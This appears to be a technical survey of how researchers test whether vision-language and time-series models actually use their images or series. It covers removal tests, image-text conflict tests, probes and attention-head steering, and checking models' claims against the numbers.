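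Models can still answer many questions from text alone, and the usual check for this may underestimate how many. Benchmark builders often tell a model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and discard the questions it gets right. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they didn't mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in 5.

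They suggest that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as though an image were present, using patterns that it does not use when guessing. The experiment does not establish this, because it covers one model and the added instruction also asked for a reason for the answer, which could have changed the accuracy by itself. Even so, a model that fails a question when told to guess may still be able to answer it without the image.

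Another experiment used a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The small model had learned which answers tend to go with which wordings and options, an advantage the radiologists did not have. The result is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA does not require reading X-rays, but it cannot show that the multimodal models failed to read them.

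Asadi and colleagues propose a fix called B-Clean, which removes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This discarded about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. Luck explains a large part of that, since at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on $1-0.8^3=49\%$ of questions. Scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret, because each model has already failed every one of them once without the image. A model that ignored images and always repeated its answers would therefore score zero, rather than the 20% expected from guessing. For this reason, Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned sets only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

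### Results across more benchmarks and newer models

Madaan and colleagues swapped pictures or questions between examples in 23 multiple-choice benchmarks and took the majority vote of three sizes of Cambrian-1, an open vision-language model from 2024. Only four benchmarks required both the right picture and the right question for the models to do much better than the random baseline. On MMBench, a general test, the models beat the baseline by 41 points with a question from a different example, because they still saw the original options, one of which often matched the picture. Benchmark designers who remove questions answerable from text can therefore end up with questions answerable from the picture and options.

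Larger models did not rely less on text. On MMMU, an earlier version of MMMU-Pro, the 34-billion-parameter model scored seven points higher than the 8-billion-parameter model, whether they were given the right pictures or the wrong ones. The whole gain could therefore have come from something other than better use of the pictures.

More recent models still lose accuracy without images, and their answers rarely mention that the image is missing. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,116 questions about laboratory data. They had already removed or rewritten questions that could be answered from text alone. Average accuracy fell from 36% with images to 21% without, so the models kept 59% of their accuracy. This share is not adjusted for chance, because the questions mix several formats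 and have no single chance score to subtract.

Without images, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 39 points to 19. The stronger models' lead therefore came partly from the images, which is evidence against the idea that these models ignore images. Only 9% of the responses without images stated that the evidence was missing and withheld an answer. The prompt asked for an answer, so this figure understates how often the models could have recognised the problem. For ten of the models, the questions differed slightly between the two runs, such as in how they presented the options. In six models with matching questions and options, the average drop was 17 points instead of 14.5.

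### Removing detail gradually

A model can give the same answer without an image by luck, especially when there are only two options. To account for this, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blur each image in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects are unrecognisable. They count an answer as unchanged only if it stays the same at every step. A model that guessed independently each time on a yes-or-no question would do this with probability $(1/2)^7$, or 0.8%.

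"Visual ignorance" refers to cases where a model can represent the relevant visual detail but that detail does not determine its answer. Across twelve benchmarks, 32% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 29% from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48% from LLaVA-v1.6-7B never changed when the visual signal was removed. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half of the answers never changed, and 93% of those were right. Accuracy over all the RePOPE questions fell from 93% to 57%.

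These figures do not by themselves show that the models ignored detail in the clear images. A model that cannot make out a picture may give the same default answer at each step rather than guess independently. Suppose a model reads clear images well and answers "no" whenever a picture is too blurred. On a test where half of the correct answers are "no", about half of its answers would never change, and those unchanged answers would be as accurate as its answers to clear images. That is close to the RePOPE result. Zhou, Zhang and Wang also note that an unchanged answer can be justified when enough evidence survives the blur.

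### Why a correct answer without the image does not show neglect

The same difficulty affects every removal test. A high score without images shows that many questions are text-sufficient, meaning the model can usually answer them correctly without the signal, but not that the model ignores an image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues also make this point, and do not claim that models never use images.

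The model that reads every X-ray perfectly is in the same position as the earlier model that read every time series perfectly. It uses every image, but it scores 100% with images and 90% without them, so its retained share is still 80% after correcting for a chance score of 50%.

Questions that the model gets wrong without the image are more informative. In this example, they are the X-rays with fractures. If the model gives the same wrong answer with the true image, that is a warning sign, but it could mean that the model either did not use the image or could not make out the fracture.

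A changed answer doesn't prove that a model used a picture's content, because the model may be responding merely to the presence of a picture. A model may also correctly ignore a picture because it is irrelevant. Madaan and colleagues describe a model that says how many layers the Earth has when shown a diagram of a brain. They treat this as a failure of multimodal reasoning, but a person who knew the answer would probably give it too.

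### Probes trained on removal tests

If removal tests could identify the individual answers in which a model ignored its image, researchers could look for signs of this inside the model. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mirage Probes* using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states to see what information those states contain.

The researchers labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the model objected that it could not see an image when none was provided. They excluded cases where the model gave confident but different answers with and without the image. To stop the probes from simply recognising topics, they reworded each question four times and looked for pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different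 labels.

On these pairs from three benchmarks combined, a linear probe on the models' internal states identified the label 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A classifier given only the response text identified it 65% and 52% of the time. The internal states therefore hold some information about the label beyond the words of the response, but not much.

The larger problem is that the label doesn't show whether the model used the image. The perfect X-ray reader would give the same answer, "no fracture", for 90% of patients with or without the image. If the wording also matched, all of those answers would count as mirage-like, even though the model had read every X-ray. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict whether the answer stays the same when the image is removed. Even a perfectly accurate probe could not distinguish a model that ignored the image from one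 that used it and found what it already expected. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are a behavioural proxy and their findings correlational.

Another version of the probe, which used the difference between the model's internal states with and without the image, was far more accurate, reaching 92% for Ovis and 77% for Qwen. But the label already depends on comparing the two responses, and the researchers often averaged the states over the words of the response. Two nearly identical answers would produce similar averages, while an answer and an objection would not. The probe may therefore be detecting that the responses differ, which the tester can see without looking inside the model.

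Ben-Levi and colleagues also suggest that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text, and in the other it builds a false image internally. They base this partly on how much the question raises the model's probability of the correct answer, compared with a prompt that only asks "What is the answer?". For Ovis, questions from MMMU-Pro raised the log-probability by 1.20 on average, while those from VQA-RAD lowered it by 0.41. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the text helps least, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model builds a false image on that benchmark. That could explain the pattern, but so could many other differences between the benchmarks. They present the idea as a hypothesis that needs experiments on the model's internal states.

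Labels that show whether a model neglects images would have to come from images that make the expected answer wrong, so that a model that uses the image answers differently from one that ignores it.

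## Testing what the model does when the image contradicts expectation or text

In a conflict test, the image contradicts either the model's own knowledge, as when a photograph shows a dog with five legs, or a statement in the prompt, as when a caption describes a red car as blue. A model can follow the image in one kind of conflict but not the other, so the two need separate tests.

### Building pairs and scoring them together

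Researchers usually create a conflict between an image and prior knowledge by editing one detail of an ordinary picture. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) had an image generator draw a subject with its usual number of parts, such as a cat with one tail, then change that number while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. People checked all 554 pairs, and the generator redrew any that failed. The checking is necessary because image generators share the biases of the models under test. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with a five-ring logo, and it often drew the usual four rings.

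The pictures in a pair should also come from the same source. If the ordinary pictures are photographs and the edited ones are generated, a model might do worse on the edited ones because they look artificial. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore generated both kinds for *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Two people then labelled each picture without knowing which answer it was meant to show.

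Scoring the two pictures together matters as much as matching them. Suppose the question is "Does this dog have four legs?" and each pair shows one dog with four legs and one with five. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, a model that always says yes scores 50% on pictures but 0% on pairs. Random guessing scores 50% on pictures and 25% on pairs.

Many papers report only the accuracy on unaltered pictures, $a_u$, and on edited ones, $a_e$. These still limit the share of pairs $P$ that the model can have got right:

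$$\max(0,\;a_u+a_e-1)\;\le\;P\;\le\;\min(a_u,\;a_e).$$

Results from Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, show how much an average can hide. They used classic optical illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal because of the circles around them, and altered versions in which the two circles really do differ. Two models had the same average:

| Model | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Average | Possible share of pairs right |
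|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 48% | 0–4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 48% | 0–46% |

GPT-5 gave the textbook answer to nearly every illusion, whether or not it fitted the picture. These figures already include another kind of pairing, in which Sun and colleagues asked whether the targets in each picture were the same and whether they were different, and required both answers to be right. This catches a model that says yes to every question about a picture, but not one that consistently gives the textbook answer to both pictures.

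### Counting legs, stripes and tails

In a 2025 study, Vo and colleagues added a leg to pictures of 91 animals, making 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs. Average accuracy was 2.12%. Across all seven kinds of picture in the study, which also included logos, flags and chessboards, it was 17%, and 76% of the answers matched what prior knowledge would suggest. The models did little better when asked directly whether a picture showed the usual version, for example "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" They were right about every original but only 25% of the altered pictures.

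CounterCount more recently tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They averaged 91.6% on unaltered images and 49.5% on altered ones, so on average they got both images right in 41% to 50% of pairs. People scored 98.9% and 97.5% after seeing each image for a few seconds, but these figures are majority votes of 25 people, and a single person would probably make more mistakes.

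The rise from 2% to 50% does not measure progress between the two studies, because CounterCount uses different images, some with very obvious edits such as a giraffe with five heads, and offers four possible answers. But the kind of mistake is the same in both. In CounterCount, 77% of the errors on altered images gave the usual count, compared with the third expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

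Missing parts misled the models more often than extra parts did. The models gave the usual count for 64–67% of images with a part removed and 22–36% of images with a part added. Accuracy on unaltered images also poorly predicted accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on unaltered images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, compared with 64.6% for Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model.

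Alzahrani and colleagues ran the models without extended reasoning. Switching it on for four of the open models raised accuracy on altered images by 3.8 points on average. The results mainly describe models that answer at once, and do not show how well the strongest current models would do with image tools and time to reason. Models also do not always use the tools they have. In tests by Vo and colleagues, o4-mini could run code to crop and enlarge images but did so on only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 23% to 25%.

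### How much of the failure is perception

The five models that Vo and colleagues tested scored 100% on unaltered pictures. This shows that the models knew the subjects, but not that they could see details such as the number of legs, because a model that recognises a puma can answer "four" without counting. A better control requires examining the same kind of visual detail but has no familiar answer.

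Weak counting may contribute to errors on altered images. In CounterCount, accuracy on these images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on unaltered images showed no such decline, probably because a model could give the usual number without counting.

Sun and colleagues made control pictures by removing the parts that create each illusion, such as the surrounding circles, and leaving the two targets. When the targets changed from equal to unequal in these controls, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97% to 52%, a drop of 44 points. With the illusion present, it fell 87 points, so about half of the drop occurred even when there was no famous illusion to remember. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy fell about 40 points with or without the illusion.

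Sun and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy with the illusion by the drop without it. The ratio is 1.97 for GPT-5, which they interpret as memory overriding vision, and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which they attribute to weak vision. Qwen's low ratio needs careful interpretation because the model scored only 22% on the original illusions, so it had little accuracy to lose when the pictures changed.

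They also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the targets carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy on altered pictures rose by 64 points. They conclude from this gain that the model could see the differences once the instruction suppressed its memory. But its accuracy on the originals fell by 84 points. A model that had switched from answering "the same" to "different" would show much the same pattern without detecting any more of the differences. The share of original and altered pictures answered correctly as pairs would help distinguish the two explanations.

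Worked examples give better evidence that the ability is often present. Wang and colleagues put 16 pictures with correct answers into the prompt before the question, half of them ordinary and half altered where possible. Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on altered pictures, compared with 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The model's parameters had not changed, so it must already have been able to extract much of the detail. Ordinary pictures had less room for improvement, which explains part of the difference but not the size of the gain on altered pictures.

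The examples helped less when the underlying skill was weak. Gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer, and examples did not reliably improve the counting of 8 to 16 plain shapes, for which there is no usual answer. On the leg-counting task, accuracy rose by 29 points on altered animals but fell by 6 on ordinary ones, so some of the gain came from giving the usual answer less often. Vo and colleagues had found that examples did not help at all, and that some models' responses included doubts about whether the examples were valid. The studies used different models and sets of examples, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

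Recognising the subject seems to trigger the usual answer. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. In CounterCount, blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, while replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing. The expectation can therefore come from the picture. A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has used the image to identify the dog but not to count its legs.

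### False statements in the prompt

To test what a model does when text contradicts the image, researchers leave the picture unchanged and add text. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write two descriptions for each picture and question, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. A third version of the prompt contained an unrelated Wikipedia passage. The correct description is a control, because without it a model that rejected all text would look perfect.

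They then took the cases in which a model gave one answer from the picture alone and another from the text alone, and recorded which answer it gave when it had both. Their text preference ratio is

$$\frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}}+p_{\text{image}}},$$

where $p_{\text{text}}$ and $p_{\text{image}}$ are the shares of answers that matched each source. With false descriptions of everyday photographs, the ratio was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell from 79% to 29%. The prompts had warned every model that the text might contain errors.

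The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so it can understate the loss of accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29%, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 51%. Many of its answers probably matched neither the image nor the text.

Deng and colleagues call this tendency "blind faith in text", a phrase that fits LLaVA-NeXT better than Claude Sonnet. Phi-3.5 favored the text more when it came before the image. Larger versions of LLaVA-NeXT favored the text less, with a text preference ratio of 68% at 34 billion parameters. Asking Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image lowered its average ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%.

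One of their tests is relevant to detecting phishing sites, which can put a false brand name in a page's code. A model must identify the brand of a web page from a screenshot and the page's code. When the code contained a false name, Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 90%.

False text can mislead a model more when it is presented as an argument. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), Zhang, Ding and colleagues tried to persuade 11 models to reject what an image showed. Performance fell by more than 48.2% on average after one round of persuasion. The drop may partly reflect how readily a model gives in to a user, which is a different fault from not using the image.

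### When the image wins

Models do not always follow the text when it contradicts the image. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* introduced *CLEVR-CONFLICT*, a dataset that pairs images with statements that contradict them. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) also found that models differed in whether they favoured the image or its caption.

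A model might follow the text only because it cannot read the picture. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, largely ruled this out by using pictures and texts that every model could interpret separately with over 95% accuracy. They asked each question twice, swapping the two options, and discarded answers that changed with the order. Most of the 20 models still preferred the text, and LLaVA-1.5-7B followed the picture in only 13% of the remaining cases. But Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 leaned towards the picture. Within every family they compared, larger models followed the picture more often.

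Models can also rely on the image too much. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. The models gave the usual colour only 18% to 56% of the time, compared with 92% to 96% when the strawberry in the picture was red. They had learned the usual colour but often reported the one in the picture instead.

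Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, found the same tendency with WHOOPS-AHA!, a set of absurd scenes paired with unfinished sentences. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, with the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, the models favoured "moon". When shown the pictures, LLaVA-NeXT favoured the common-sense completion in only 27% of the scenes. This figure is low partly because Ortu and colleagues designed the sentences so that the picture would change the answer.

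Models in the LLaVA-NeXT family (also called LLaVA-v1.6) follow the image when it contradicts their own knowledge, but follow the prompt when its text contradicts the image. A single score for how much a model favours text would hide this difference. The difference also makes it harder to attribute every failure to the language prior.

The colour and counting results seem to conflict, since the models reported the blue they saw but not the fifth leg. Colour may be easier to read from an image than a count. Deng and colleagues found that models tended to follow the picture when they were confident about it and unsure about the text, and to follow the text when the reverse was true. A model that is unsure of its count might give the usual number for the same reason, but this is a guess, because the studies used different models and questions.

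### Changing the preference from inside

Several groups have changed these preferences by editing a model's internal states as it answers. Most worked on attention heads, the attention calculations that run side by side within each layer.

Ortu and colleagues identified 20 attention heads that favoured the common-sense word and 20 that favoured the word suggested by the picture. They then changed how strongly these heads attended to text and image tokens at the last position before the answer. LLaVA-NeXT favoured the common-sense word in as many as 74% of the scenes or as few as 16%, depending on the direction of the change. Applying the same change to 100 random heads had little effect. Weakening the heads that favoured the picture did not change accuracy on POPE, which tests whether the model can tell if an object is present, so these heads do not matter for ordinary object recognition.

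Lietzow and colleagues removed attention heads by setting their output to zero. The heads they singled out were 2.5% to 4.8% of the total. When they removed the ones that helped produce the usual colour, 68% to 96% of the answers that had correctly given that colour switched to the colour in the picture. Only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers changed when the question asked about the picture. They conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and need a few extra heads to answer from memory.

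That conclusion depends on how they chose the heads. They chose them by comparing a question about the colour "here" with one about the colour "usually", so some of the heads may carry the instruction rather than the remembered colour. When they instead chose heads by changing the picture, removing those heads changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the answers about the picture. So in at least one model, reporting the picture's colour also depended on a small set of heads.

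The *CLEVR-CONFLICT* experiments changed a different part of the layer, the small network that processes each position after attention. Replacing its output in the layers where the answer formed flipped 73.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's text-following answers but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. LLaVA's preference seems to be spread over more of the model. Adding a fixed vector to the internal states could push either model towards the picture or the text without retraining. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report a similar method that also improved results on several ordinary tasks.

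Adding a fixed vector that makes the model rely more on the image will also make it discount a correct caption, because the vector doesn't change with which source is right. Hua and colleagues found heads that are more selective, promoting the answer from whichever source the instruction names. Manipulating these heads can improve performance, but someone still has to know which source to ask for.

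### What a conflict test can fairly call an error

Following expectation over the picture is sometimes the better policy. Suppose a model misreads an ordinary dog as having five legs 5% of the time and reads a five-legged dog correctly 90% of the time. If one dog in 10,000 has five legs, the probability that a dog really has five when the model reads "five" is

$$\frac{0.0001\times0.9}{0.0001\times0.9+0.9999\times0.05}\approx0.002.$$

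Suppose a model distinguishes four-legged from five-legged dogs correctly 95% of the time. Five-legged dogs are so rare in ordinary photographs that a count of five is probably a mistake, and the model should answer "four". In a test where half the dogs have five legs, a count of five is 95% likely to be right, and the model should answer "five". A model that still answers "four" may therefore be applying a rule that works for ordinary photographs but fails in the test.

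If the models erred only because they were sensibly cautious about unlikely pictures, telling them about the alterations should correct most of their mistakes. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered and asked them to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Such caution therefore explains little of the failure, unless the models failed to act on the warning.

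The same reasoning applies to text in the prompt. A doctor with a blurred scan and a clear written report may be right to trust the report. Deng and colleagues found that models leaned towards the source they were more confident about, which is reasonable if the confidence is justified. This tendency becomes dangerous when someone else controls the text, as on a phishing page.

A wrong answer is therefore easiest to call an error when the question makes clear which source to use and the model can read that source when it is given alone. "How many legs does this dog have?" makes clear that the answer should come from the picture, while "How many legs does a dog have?" is about general knowledge, even if the picture shows five. The unfinished sentence about the wolf doesn't indicate a source, so both "moon" and "sun" are defensible, and the result measures a preference. The same is true when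 a prompt includes a picture and a contradictory text without indicating which to trust. The most useful response may then be to point out the contradiction, but a test that forces a choice between two answers, or discards uncertain ones, gives no credit for this.

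## Checking a time-series model's answers against the numbers

A time series is a list of numbers, so a formula is enough to check many of a model's statements about it. If a model says that a dog in a photograph has four legs, someone has to look at the picture to check.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Take the series 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 41, 26, 27, 28, 27, 26, 25, and suppose a model answers "rises steadily, no spikes". That answer makes three claims:

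| Claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The series rises overall | A straight line fitted to the 12 values climbs 0.54 per step | Supported |
| The rise is steady | 4 of the 11 steps go down, including the last 3 | Contradicted |
| There are no spikes | The sixth value, 41, is 16 above the average of its neighbours, and a typical step is 1 | Contradicted |

*ChartFI* (2026), a benchmark of chart descriptions, scores faithfulness as one minus the share of claims that are wrong. Here two of the three claims are wrong, so the score is $1-2/3=0.33$. The score depends on how the tester splits the answer. If "rises steadily" counts as one claim instead of two, the answer has only two claims, both false, and the score is 0. *TimeSage-EV* (2026), which evaluates longer reports on time series, limits this choice by having a model split each report into at most ten claims with one fact each,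 such as a number, a date or a direction.

Definitions can matter even more. A common rule calls a value a spike if it lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. The mean here is 25.8 and the standard deviation is 5.2, so 41 is only 2.9 standard deviations away and the false claim would pass. This happens because the spike itself raises the standard deviation. "Steadily" is even vaguer. *LLaTiSA* (2026) instructs judges to allow rounding and to reject a trend claim only if it is opposite to the data or presents a short fluctuation as a trend over the whole series. "Rises steadily" might pass under such a lenient rule, so testers should fix their definitions before they see any answers.

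Counting contradictions also favours answers that make few claims. For example, "The series starts at 20" is correct but omits the spike. TimeSage-EV therefore also checks whether a report covers a list of expected points.

Real captions contain the same kind of error. Zhou and colleagues show one that says an index "increased steadily", although it dipped in 2014 and declined after 2017. The caption also dates the peak to 2018 instead of 2017. When they withheld the numbers and left only the line plot, the model invented a value of 90.5 for 2009 and a spike to 105 in 2014.

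### Using a model as the checker

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, checked the written reasoning of two specialised models. TimeOmni-1 receives the series as text, and TimeOmni-VL receives it as a plot. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, extracted each claim about the series and compared it with the numbers. The numbers supported 49% of TimeOmni-1's claims and 50% of TimeOmni-VL's. The remaining claims cannot all be counted as false, because they include some that the numbers could not settle.

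Only 2% of TimeOmni-1's explanations and 11% of TimeOmni-VL's passed a strict check of the whole text. Low pass rates are expected when half the claims lack support. If each claim independently had a 50% chance of being supported, all the claims in a five-claim explanation would be supported about 3% of the time. TimeOmni-VL's reasoning still agreed with its final answer 92% of the time, so such agreement is weak evidence that the reasoning fits the data.

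The judge seems to have been good at this task. A person who labelled 240 of the claims without seeing its labels agreed with it on 96% of them. Weaker judges may not be as reliable. Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *TSQueryBench*, tested six models on 500 synthetic series, with ten kinds of question about features such as spikes, shifts in the mean and changes in volatility. Each series came with a correct explanation, one with numbers altered by up to 15%, and a false one. The models had to write their own explanation, choose the best of the three, and grade single explanations as correct, partly correct or wrong:

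| Model | Writing | Choosing (chance 33%) | Grading (chance 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models evaluate explanations much more reliably than they write them. This holds for Qwen-3, which scored 84% at evaluation, or 76% after correcting for guessing. But Claude 3 Haiku's evaluation score falls from 41% to 12% with the same correction, which is close to chance and well below its writing score.

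The generator also made the false explanations wordy and hedged, so a judge could recognise them by style. A judge that rejected them on style and guessed between the other two would be right half the time without reading the numbers. Hiding the series from the judge would show how much of its accuracy comes from wording.

Code is the better checker for some questions, such as those about volatility. No model wrote a correct explanation for more than 4% of these. In one case, Qwen-3 noticed that the series had become calmer but put the change at position 34 instead of 45 and gave no standard deviations. A few lines of code would show that the standard deviation was 7.17 before the change and 3.25 after. However, in a comparison on 16 chart descriptions, *ChartFI* found that errors in model-written code undermined its advantage over a model judge, and that splitting descriptions into single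 facts sometimes lost information.

### The TimeSense diagnosis

Zhang and colleagues designed TimeSense because they believed that text-only supervision causes contradictions like these. They plotted the loss at each token of the reference answers and found that descriptive words accounted for much more of the loss than numbers taken from the series. When the model generated tokens about the series, it attended mainly to the instructions. They conclude that training teaches the model to match phrases and gradually ignore the series, so they add a loss that makes it reconstruct the input series.

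The loss pattern is compatible with that account but does not establish it. Descriptive words can have a high loss because the choice of wording is hard to predict. Numbers can have a low loss because they are easy to guess or because the model extracts them from the series. Measuring the loss on the same numbers with a different series in the prompt would separate these two explanations. The attention pattern is also ambiguous, since the model needs the instructions to determine what to write about.

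The group's benchmark, EvalTS, gives more direct evidence of what models get wrong. It scores answers against known features of synthetic series. These are some of the results for existing models, with GPT-5, released in 2025, as the strongest general one:

| Task | Qwen2.5-14B | ChatTS-14B | Time-MQA-7B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trend, one series | 95% | 99% | 41% | 95% |
| Highest or lowest value, one series | 86% | 30% | 56% | 98% |
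| Spikes, one series | 30% | 79% | 21% | 90% |
| Change points, one series | 18% | 3% | 6% | 32% |
| Dividing a series into segments | 15% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Anomalies under a rule set by the user | 0% | 46% | 2% | 46% |

ChatTS found 79% of the spikes, which it could hardly have done without using the series. It was almost perfect on the overall trend but failed to locate where the trend changed. Those two trend results alone would fit a model that had learned the usual description and missed the details. ChatTS was also weak at finding the highest or lowest value, while its text-only relative Qwen2.5 scored 86% on that task. This suggests that ChatTS has trouble reading exact values through its encoder.

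TimeSense-14B scored 98% on change points and 88% on segments. Zhang and colleagues used the same generator for the benchmark and for 100,000 of their training examples, so part of its lead over other models may come from tasks and answer formats that those models had never seen. Two other results support this explanation. A version trained without the reconstruction loss still scored 87% on change points. On two existing multiple-choice sets about trends and outliers, with series of 512 points, TimeSense-14B scored 93% and 99%, and ChatTS scored 92% and 99%. But familiarity with the tasks is not enough for a high score, because a 7-billion-parameter TimeSense scored only 5% on change points.

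### Questions that need the series

A removal test is most informative when the wording of the questions doesn't hint at the answers. Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2025) tried to build such questions about human movement for *QuAnTS*. Each series records 72 coordinates of a skeleton at 320 moments as it performs four actions, and a question might ask how often an action occurred. To check whether the questions could be answered without the series, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the questions and answers alone. It scored 33.3% on questions with three options, the same as guessing. With a written list of the true actions, it scored 99.98%.

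The yes-or-no questions are a less reliable test of whether the model uses the series, because it scored 64.5% on them without the series. With about 5,000 such test questions, random guessing would rarely score more than a point or two from 50%, so something in the wording must help the model, although Divo and colleagues call its score close to random.

Adding the series as text left both scores unchanged, at 34% and 63%, but on open questions it raised the average rating by a model judge from 0.21 to 0.88 out of 1. This kind of model could evidently extract information from the series, but the benefit appeared in only one answer format. Testing a single format could therefore give the wrong impression of whether a model can use its input.

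### Six ways to change a series

Chen and colleagues collected 2,600 questions from existing benchmarks and changed the series in six ways while leaving the question alone. They tested TimeOmni-1, TimeOmni-VL, ChatTS and Time-MQA, which reads the series as text. On questions about patterns such as trends and cycles, accuracy was as follows:

| Series supplied | What survives | TimeOmni-1 | ChatTS | Time-MQA | TimeOmni-VL |
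|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | 61% | 60% | 55% | 58% |
| Shuffled | The values but not their order | 48% | 48% | 52% | 50% |
| Random noise | Approximate mean and spread | 44% | 46% | 50% | 51% |
| Flat line at the mean | The level | 26% | 24% | 33% | 19% |
| Zeros | The length | 26% | 24% | 33% | 19% |
| Taken from another question | A real but wrong series | 52% | 59% | 53% | 56% |
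| None | The question only | 53% | 59% | 44% | 59% |

ChatTS's accuracy fell by less than one point when the series was removed and by 36 points when it was replaced with a flat line. Someone who ran only the first test could conclude that the model ignores the series, and someone who ran only the second could conclude that it depends on the series completely. A flat line has no trend or cycle, so a model that reads it should abandon its original answer. The 36-point drop therefore shows that ChatTS responds to the series it receives, while the result without a series shows that the real data added almost nothing to its overall accuracy on these questions.

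The scores were equal with and without the series, but many individual answers changed. Removing the series changed 31% of ChatTS's answers, with 14% going from right to wrong and 13% from wrong to right. For TimeOmni-VL, 48% changed. Rewording the prompt while keeping the series would show how many answers change for reasons other than the missing series.

Without the time series, each system gave one answer to every anomaly-detection question. ChatTS always answered "anomalous" and scored 54%, and the other three always answered "normal" and scored 46%. These scores only reflect how often each answer was correct.

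Shuffling tests only whether a model uses the order of the values. ChatTS detected anomalies better after shuffling, rising from 62% to 69%, probably because an extreme value stands out in any position. *Large language models surpass domain-specific architectures for antepartum electronic fetal monitoring analysis* (2025) reports that shuffling heart-rate recordings had little effect on a Llama-8B that received them as text. Its AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5, fell from 0.849 to 0.813, while that of a network designed for signals fell from 0.824 to 0.675. The language model probably relied more on the level and spread of the values than on their order.

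Some models do depend on the series. *Lotus* (2026) describes a small model that identified sleep stages with 70.5% accuracy. Shuffling the series, replacing it with noise and setting it to zero each reduced accuracy to 45.2%, about the same as the 45.3% that always naming the most common stage would score.

### When changing the series changes the right answer

Flattening two series makes both ranges zero, so "A has the larger range" is no longer true. A tester who keeps the old answer would mark a model wrong for answering correctly about the flattened series. Chen and colleagues therefore recalculated the answers to comparison questions wherever a formula allowed it. TimeOmni-1's accuracy on the altered series was 42% against the old answers and 73% against the new ones.

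Most of the answers that changed came from flat lines and zeros, which are easy to recognise. Series taken from another question are a harder test, because the model has to follow one realistic series instead of another. In the 67 such cases where the right answer changed, ChatTS gave the new answer 67% of the time and the old one 16%. Time-MQA gave the new answer 45% of the time and the old one 27%.

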